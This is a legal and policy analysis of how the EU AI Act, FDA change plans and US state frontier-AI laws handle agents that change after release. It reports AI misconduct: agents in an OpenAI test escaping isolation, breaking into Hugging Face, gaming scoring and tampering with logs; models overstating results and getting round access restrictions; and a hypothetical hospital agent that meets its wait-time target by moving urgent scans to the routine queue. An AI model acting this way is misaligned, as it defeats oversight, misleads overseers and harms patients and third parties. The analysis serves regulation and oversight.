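Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider designs and tests its permissions, approval steps and stop buttons, and does most of the other work the AI Act requires. The Act therefore relies on an assumption from product-safety law, that the system people use will be the same as the one that was tested.

The assumption is safe for most products. Nannini and colleagues trace terms such as "conformity assessment" and "substantial modification" to the New Legislative Framework, the system behind more than 70 EU regulations and directives on goods such as toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels. Apart from wear such as rust, a pressure vessel changes only when someone modifies it. If someone welds on a new valve, an inspector can establish who did it and when, and check whether the old certificate still holds. The assumption also works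 well enough for ordinary software, because updates arrive as numbered releases.

Rules that rely on inspecting each new release are poorly suited to an agent with a memory. The small language model in the tests described earlier behaved very differently once it had a record of past attempts, although its weights stayed the same. There was no release to inspect, and arguably nobody had made the change.

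### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system is substantial if it meets two conditions. First, it must come after the system has gone on the market or into service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. Second, it must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed. A change is therefore not substantial if the provider properly planned for it, however large it is, or if it affects neither compliance nor intended purpose.

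Legally, a substantial modification turns the product into a new AI system. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the changed system stays with the customer who already has it. If the customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider. The new assessment may take less work than a full one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

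CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, published that report in June. One of its examples is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the first assessment.

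Four milder versions are harder to judge:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the latest 12 months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Adjusting the settings changes neither the code nor the training data, but it may change who gets an interview. In all four versions, much depends on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice, since a broad one costs more at the start but saves reassessments later. A provider might also be tempted to describe future changes so loosely that everything counts as foreseen.

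### Changes settled in advance, and feedback loops

Article 43(4) has an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. To qualify, the provider must have determined the changes and their effect on performance by the time of the initial assessment, and must describe them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. According to CERRE, the exemption can cover learning from users' reactions, as long as the system stays within the limits of the risk assessment.

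A provider could write that a recruitment system will adjust the weight it gives to years of experience once a month, by no more than 10%, and that an automatic test will block any adjustment that cuts the share of women on shortlists by more than two percentage points. A vaguer statement, such as "the system will improve with use", would hardly be enough. But nobody outside the company might read the description before the product goes on sale, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for seven of the eight areas on the high-risk list, all except biometrics. An authority can demand the documentation later.

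Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, a recruitment agent might learn from managers' hiring decisions. If it ranks graduates of one university slightly too high, managers interview more of them and so hire more, and those hires count as evidence for the ranking in the next round of training. Low-ranked applicants get no interviews, so the system gets no evidence that it ranked them wrongly. The developer could weaken this feedback loop by having managers interview a few low-ranked applicants at random each month.

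This duty is narrow because it concerns biased outputs that return as inputs. Cursor's coding model learned to issue broken tool calls because its reward was badly designed, which hardly fits that description. In a high-risk system, the general requirements of accuracy and robustness would cover such a fault better.

The Act does not define "continues to learn", so it is also unclear whether the phrase covers an agent that only writes notes to itself. If it does not, the feedback-loop duty does not apply to the agent, yet the provider can still avoid reassessment by planning for the notes under Article 3(23). It seems better to read the phrase as covering such agents, because nothing in the wording limits learning to changes in weights, and a biased note can distort later decisions just as a biased weight can.

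### Three explanations for one changed ranking

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can change after release. For example, a recruitment agent might begin ranking applicants lower if they have career breaks.

An agent's change in behaviour is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented that kind of behaviour and assessed its risks. For example, when a job description stresses recent experience, the agent may look for it with a search tool from its documented catalogue.

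**Continued learning.** Every night a training program updates the model's weights based on managers' choices, and managers have been passing over people with career breaks. Nannini and colleagues think such updates could count as a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered them.

**Emergent drift.** In March the agent saved a note that applicants with gaps in their CVs often withdraw, and it has relied on the note ever since. This is behavioural drift, a gradual change in what a deployed system does without a deliberate new release. Nannini and colleagues also count unforeseen ways of using tools, combinations of tools that take an agent beyond its documented uses, and strategies for getting around oversight as drift.

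The employer sees the same list in all three cases. The law firm Bristows warns that the mechanisms may look identical from outside unless the provider has kept a replayable history of the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Chance is another possible explanation, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. To rule out chance, the provider would have to restore the agent as it was in February, run it and the current version many times on the same applications, and compare the results.

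Nannini and colleagues want providers to version an agent's working state by saving snapshots of its tools, memory and permissions at set intervals. Providers would also continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment, and a written procedure would set out how to decide whether Article 3(23) applies.

An agent's memory often contains personal data. Nannini and colleagues argue that data protection and conformity assessment lead to the same design, a memory that is bounded, auditable and erasable. But the two can also conflict. If an applicant has her data erased, the provider may also have to remove it from the old snapshots, which would make a replay of February inexact.

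### Whether untraceable drift keeps an agent off the market

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". They reason that a provider has to show that its system still behaves within the limits of the conformity assessment. A provider that can't detect departures from those limits can't show effective human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging or monitoring after sale, all of which the Act requires.

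This is premature as a statement of the law in December 2026. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April that the requirements were already binding, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them. On the European Parliament's timeline, December 2027 is the earliest that the high-risk rules could stop a company from selling such an agent.

Some agents may stay outside the rules for longer, because the high-risk duties apply to most systems sold before the cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. An agent whose memory has transformed its behaviour arguably still has its original design, in which case it could drift for years without becoming subject to those duties.

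The argument is strong once the requirements apply, particularly because Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider that could never detect such a situation from its logs would have trouble explaining how it complies.

Still, much depends on the word "untraceable". Most agents leave some trace, and the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, not proof about every behaviour. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, which found that drift in multi-agent systems follows an uneven course that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect. They add that no published method yet allows a provider to demonstrate conformity for such systems. If no provider can produce the evidence, authorities will have to keep all such systems off the market or accept weaker evidence, and the second seems more likely.

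A provider can also limit drift instead of tracing it. It could wipe the agent's memory every night, which would delete the note about career breaks. But the agent would then never get better at the job, and many customers buy agents with memory for that improvement. The provider could also enforce permissions outside the model, so that nothing the agent learns gives it new powers, although the agent could still rank people badly with the powers it has.

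### What CERRE proposes

CERRE looks at the same rules mainly from the perspective of companies that update their products often. It wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that providers don't put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the report's series, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. The concern is still reasonable, because a patch that removes a bias should not have to wait months for paperwork.

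The report also addresses the opposite risk, that a provider could change a system completely through updates that are each too small to count as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates add up to a large one. If 12 monthly updates each lowered accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point, comparing December's version with November's would show almost no change, but comparing it with the assessed version would show a loss of six points. The same check would work well for drift, because it doesn't require anyone to identify when the system changed. CERRE adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies.

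CERRE's list of changes that can affect compliance covers the model, tools, data sources, instructions, safety filters and human oversight. By this logic, an employer that cuts the number of people reviewing an agent's decisions from five to one might substantially modify the system without changing its software.

The test in Article 3(23) compares a system with its assessed baseline, so it cannot be applied to an agent that never had a conformity assessment, such as a general-purpose office agent outside the high-risk class. Such an agent may change a great deal before anyone has a legal reason to examine it.

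### Guidelines still to come

The European Commission is supposed to fill in the details. In January 2026 it promised, in *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), to issue guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year, and in June CERRE listed substantial modification among the subjects in preparation. No guidelines on substantial modification appear to have come out by early December. Other work on the high-risk rules is also unfinished. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* opened that template for comment only on 16 November, with a deadline of 15 January 2027.

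In the meantime, providers can borrow from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose definition of substantial modification has the same structure. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance on 27 July that explains the term and contains 67 examples covering the Act as a whole. According to CERRE, which worked from an earlier draft, a manufacturer should ask whether an update opens new routes for attack and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. These questions also work well for an agent that gains a tool or a permission, but they are of little use for a ranking that slowly becomes unfair, because no attacker is involved.

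### Sub-goals and the intended purpose

Forming a sub-goal usually doesn't change the system. When the grid agent in the earlier example decided to postpone the transformer's maintenance, its weights, tools and instructions could have been the same as an hour before. The decision came from the software working as built, and the same software might have planned differently a week later.

A sub-goal does not change the intended purpose either, because Article 3(12) defines that purpose by what the provider says about the product. The European Commission's draft guidelines contrast intended purpose with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it, but a harmful sub-goal may fit neither category.

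Suppose a gas company uses an agent to recover unpaid bills by arranging instalments. After some weeks, the agent finds that customers pay faster if it phones them at work, where colleagues may overhear. Its purpose is still to recover bills, and nobody at the company has misused it. If the agent was outside the AI Act's high-risk class when the company bought it, it remains outside. The calls may still break consumer or data protection law, and liability law would determine who pays for any harm.

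Classification has to be based on something that stays the same long enough for someone to assess it. If sub-goals could change a system's class, a provider might need a new conformity assessment at 14:05 for a plan that the agent made at 14:04 and will drop at 14:10.

For high-risk systems, the Act deals with sub-goals through risk management. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard for this article requires providers to consider autonomy and adaptiveness. If the grid agent is high-risk, its provider should therefore work out in advance what the agent might postpone, switch off or ignore to meet its target. The provider of the debt-collection agent has no such duty under the Act. This gap is the law's main weakness on sub-goals, and a better definition of substantial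 modification would not fix it.

CERRE raises a harder case, in which a general-purpose agent's own planning leads it into a listed high-risk use that no one chose. Article 25 covers customers who change a system's purpose, and CERRE finds it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. It asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it. Without that guidance, an interview-booking agent that starts choosing whom to invite may be doing a high-risk job while no company has clearly taken on the duties.

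### A level for systems that change their own goals

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, grades systems by their level of automation. At full automation, a system performs its entire mission without outside intervention. At the next level up, a system can modify its goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Nannini and colleagues say in a footnote that this capability belongs to "the domain of science fiction".

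If a system has to meet every part of the definition, they may well be right about products on the market. People still set the overall goal and can usually see what the system does and switch it off. Even Cursor's model, which learned habits nobody wanted, changed inside a training loop that engineers ran, watched and corrected.

Each part on its own is much closer to current practice. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that combine tools to go beyond their documented uses, which is close to changing the domain of use. They also warn of agents that develop ways to get around oversight. Anthropic's October disclosures, described in the previous section, included cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions on real websites, although its task had not changed.

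An agent needs little technical skill to change its own goals if it can edit the file containing its standing instructions, and coding agents edit files routinely. The change happens "without oversight" if nobody reviews the edits. Customers of Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, for example, can choose not to review changes to an agent's memory. A memory is not a goal, but a saved instruction can work like one. The highest ISO level therefore partly describes how an organisation sets up an agent, and a careless organisation could come close to it with ordinary tools. Calling that level science fiction may lead providers to leave it out of their risk assessments. An AI system that helps to build its successor is a separate matter, because the successor is a new model whose developer has its own duties.

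### The American plan for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get planned changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

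A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes and states whether they are automatic and whether they apply to every device or only those at one site. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria set in advance, and release it. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use.

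Article 43(4) has the same basic idea, and CERRE assumes in its hospital example that an update under a plan declared in advance would probably not be a substantial modification. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas an EU provider of recruitment software approves its own. The Chinese notice on phones with preinstalled agents, described earlier, instead requires a separate plan for each update.

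For example, a hypothetical hospital agent looks for bleeding in head scans and sets the order in which radiologists read them. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it every three months on new scans of adults from the same types of scanner. Each new version must pass a test on 2,000 stored scans. It must find the bleed in at least 92% of the 400 scans that show one and correctly clear at least 88% of the other 1,600.

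| Version | Bleeds found | Other scans cleared | Result under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| As authorised | 372 of 400 (93%) | 1,440 of 1,600 (90%) | Starting point |
| March update | 378 of 400 (94.5%) | 1,424 of 1,600 (89%) | Inside |
| June update | 388 of 400 (97%) | 1,360 of 1,600 (85%) | Breach |
| March update, still running in August | 378 of 400 (94.5%) | 1,424 of 1,600 (89%) | No change to test |

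The manufacturer can release the March update at once. It cannot release the June update under the plan because that version raises 80 more false alarms than the authorised one, although it also finds 16 more bleeds and some radiologists might prefer it. The manufacturer can retrain the software and try again, or ask the FDA to authorise the new balance between detections and false alarms. If it had added children's scans to the training data so that paediatric wards could use the agent, the update would have breached the plan however well it scored, because the plan covers only adults.

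Even the March update can cause problems in other systems. In CERRE's example, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its vendor recalibrates it under a plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two of the other systems use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to set the threshold for ward alarms. They may now receive values outside the range on which their vendors validated them, so the alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

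In August the head-scan agent has a different kind of problem. The hospital has told it to keep the average wait for urgent scans below 15 minutes. With 40 urgent scans a day, the average is 18 minutes. Thirty of them wait 14 minutes on average, while ten borderline scans, which take longer to assign, wait an average of 30. The agent adopts the sub-goal of shortening the urgent list and moves the ten borderline scans to the routine queue. The average urgent wait falls to 14 minutes, which meets the hospital's target, but ten patients with a suspected bleed wait several hours.

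The manufacturer has released no update, and the agent would score the same as it did in March, because the test measures whether it finds bleeds, not where it puts the scans afterwards. The hospital could discover the problem by tracking the wait for every scan the agent has marked as suspicious, whichever queue it is in. It could also prevent the problem with a fixed rule in the scheduling software that blocks any move of such a scan to the routine queue without a radiologist's approval.

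## Duties on developers of the most capable models

The AI Act's rules on substantial modification apply to products assessed for a stated purpose. Other rules apply to the underlying general-purpose model and the company that trained it, regardless of how customers use the model. Whether they apply depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a rough proxy for what a model can do. They can therefore cover the developer of a model used in an office agent, even if the agent is not on the high-risk list, and some apply before the developer has released anything.

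### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

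The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model against theft and tampering; and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems.

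The code of practice of July 2025 explains how to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Signatories should also consider whether a model can evade oversight, improve itself or automate AI research. These provisions address self-modifying systems more directly than the test for substantial modification does, because they don't depend on the purpose for which a model is sold.

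Each signatory writes its own framework, in which it defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, sets how much risk it will accept, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It must report incidents on the same timetable as for high-risk systems, with an added five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

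### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate largely the same developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the Illinois duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws copy much of California's text, including its main definitions.

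All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations falls under only the EU rules, but another 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and bring it under the state laws too. Improvements to the software around the model do not count, so better memory and tools could make an agent much more capable without bringing its developer closer to the threshold. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

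The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

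- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The last two describe what an agent might do, although none of the laws uses the word.

The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. They largely let companies define "substantially modified", since each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. The EU's corresponding test for high-risk systems is hard to apply, but an authority can apply it without first consulting the provider's policy.

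Developers must also report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury from loss of control of a model, and the second is death or injury from unauthorised access to its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

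| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | The same, from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office for frontier AI | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
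| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Required outside checks | Evaluators under the code, with exceptions | None | None | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Models used only inside the company | Uncertain | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries |

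If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour deadline can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses a similar test, so developers in New York and Illinois gain little by delaying a conclusion about whether an incident occurred.

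The state laws' penalties are small compared with the EU's. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of $600 million, or 3% of its turnover, while a $1 million state penalty would be 0.005%. The state penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but faces no such penalty if it doesn't.

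New York has gone furthest in setting up an agency. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can make its own rules and so can add reporting duties without a new law. The office made its first full-time hire in September, and the governor said the state might also require a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

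### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that take effect at release come late for a model that helps to build other models. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and never sells it, so no customer or product inspector sees it. The company uses thousands of copies to design a successor that goes on sale in November. If the March model has learned to hide failed tests, it may have distorted eight months of research, including the safety tests of its successor.

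Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, according to Narayan (2026) in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

Under the California and New York laws, a large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule, while New York's office has to agree to it. The summaries are confidential. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments when SB 53 was amended. They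 also cover only what the company has assessed and chosen to include.

EU law is less clear. The AI Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A recital also exempts a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. The AI Office could argue that a model which designs the next product is essential to providing it. The company could reply that the March model was used only for research. The EU has the largest fines, but until this question is settled, it may not be able to apply them to the model in the example.

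None of the four laws sets a level of automated research at which a developer has to slow down or stop, so companies have set their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assigned to assist each researcher. Its "Critical" threshold was either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of developing each generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set a more modest first threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) included a threshold for a model that could replace any team of Google's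 AI researchers at a similar cost.

These thresholds are hard to compare and even harder to measure. Whether a model is "as useful as a mid-career engineer" depends on which tasks the engineer would have done, and the company that sets the threshold usually also decides whether a model has crossed it. Companies can also rewrite the documents, and Axios reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would do so.

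Outside measurements give mixed results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the judgement that goes into choosing experiments. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

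In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

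Both results can be right, because a model may be excellent at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem and still be poor at finding a new approach. A company could speed up much of its research with the first ability alone, and this might happen long before any model met a threshold based on replacing researchers. The overstated write-ups also matter for regulation, because companies may come to rely on models to draft the risk assessments they summarise for the state.

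### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, with the safeguards that normally block such work switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, according to Narayan. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

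METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

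**Incident reporting in the EU.** The duty to report serious incidents was already binding in July, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that the incident was reportable.

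It is doubtful that the Act required a report, for at least two reasons. First, the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and a break-in at a software platform is not obviously any of these. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, fits better because it expressly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting. Second, the Act may not cover an unreleased model, so the case for a duty to report would have been weaker if every agent had run on the research model, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

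The uncertainty has already affected a second incident, known as RubyGems. OpenAI filed no formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before the duty to report applies.

California's SB 53 was in force, but three of the four kinds of incident it covers do not fit, since nobody has reported a death or an injury and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth is deception, and the agents' tampering with logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but it probably does not apply because this evaluation was designed to test hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate "materially increased"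 catastrophic risk. If the episode did, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in November.

**Notice in New York and Illinois.** Neither state's law was in force. If both had been, the deception category had applied, and OpenAI had established the facts on 13 July, reports would have been due in New York and Illinois by 16 July, at the AI Office under the code by 18 July, and in California by 28 July. None of these reporting rules requires a developer whose agents have attacked a company to warn that company.

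The AI Office's follow-up is an early test of its new powers. It has sent requests for information to OpenAI, and to Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go well beyond a single incident form and concern how the companies run models internally, where it is least certain that the Act applies.

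### OpenAI's pause and the White House Accord

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

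The review before staff use is especially useful because it covers a stage that EU law may not. California can also seek a penalty under SB 53 if a large developer includes such a review in its published framework and then skips it. But the state laws give no agency an express power to order a pause, so the decision to stop remained with the company. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers agree on limits to capability, The Next Web reported in November.

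The federal government has also chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

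The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards exist. That may be sensible if the auditors help to prepare for the standards, but an audit completed in January would have to use other criteria. The Accord also has no statutory penalty. A company that sells to the federal government might still worry more about breaking the Accord than about a state fine, if officials treat a broken promise as a reason to buy elsewhere.

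### Self-written frameworks and outside audits

There are good reasons to let developers write their own frameworks. They know their models best, and a legislature that fixed a list of safety tests in 2024 would probably have omitted some that matter now, such as whether 1,200 isolated agents can find a way to talk to each other. SB 53 also gives these frameworks some legal force by penalising developers that break them.

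But this arrangement rewards developers for promising less. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model before its staff use it, and another promises only to "consider" outside testing. If neither brings in outsiders, only the first has broken the law. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. None of the other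 state laws requires such an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

The audit mainly concerns compliance. An auditor would have to report that the first developer skipped its promised tests, but could give the second a clean report. The law does not expressly require the auditor to assess whether the second developer's models are safe.

One broader review, which METR published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect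 a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A compliance audit might have missed most of this, because Anthropic could have followed every step of its framework and still relied on methods that would not detect a more dangerous model. The finding about monitoring also supports the Illinois rule on unredacted access, because the public version would have given readers too favourable an impression. It matters for incident reporting too, since a 72-hour deadline that starts only when the company learns of an incident does little good if its monitors miss it.

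Reviews that depend on a company's consent have limits. After the Hugging Face incident, the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to a copy of their report posted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder.

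The EU comes closest to compulsory access, since the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it still depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, which would also help establish whether a model has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold.

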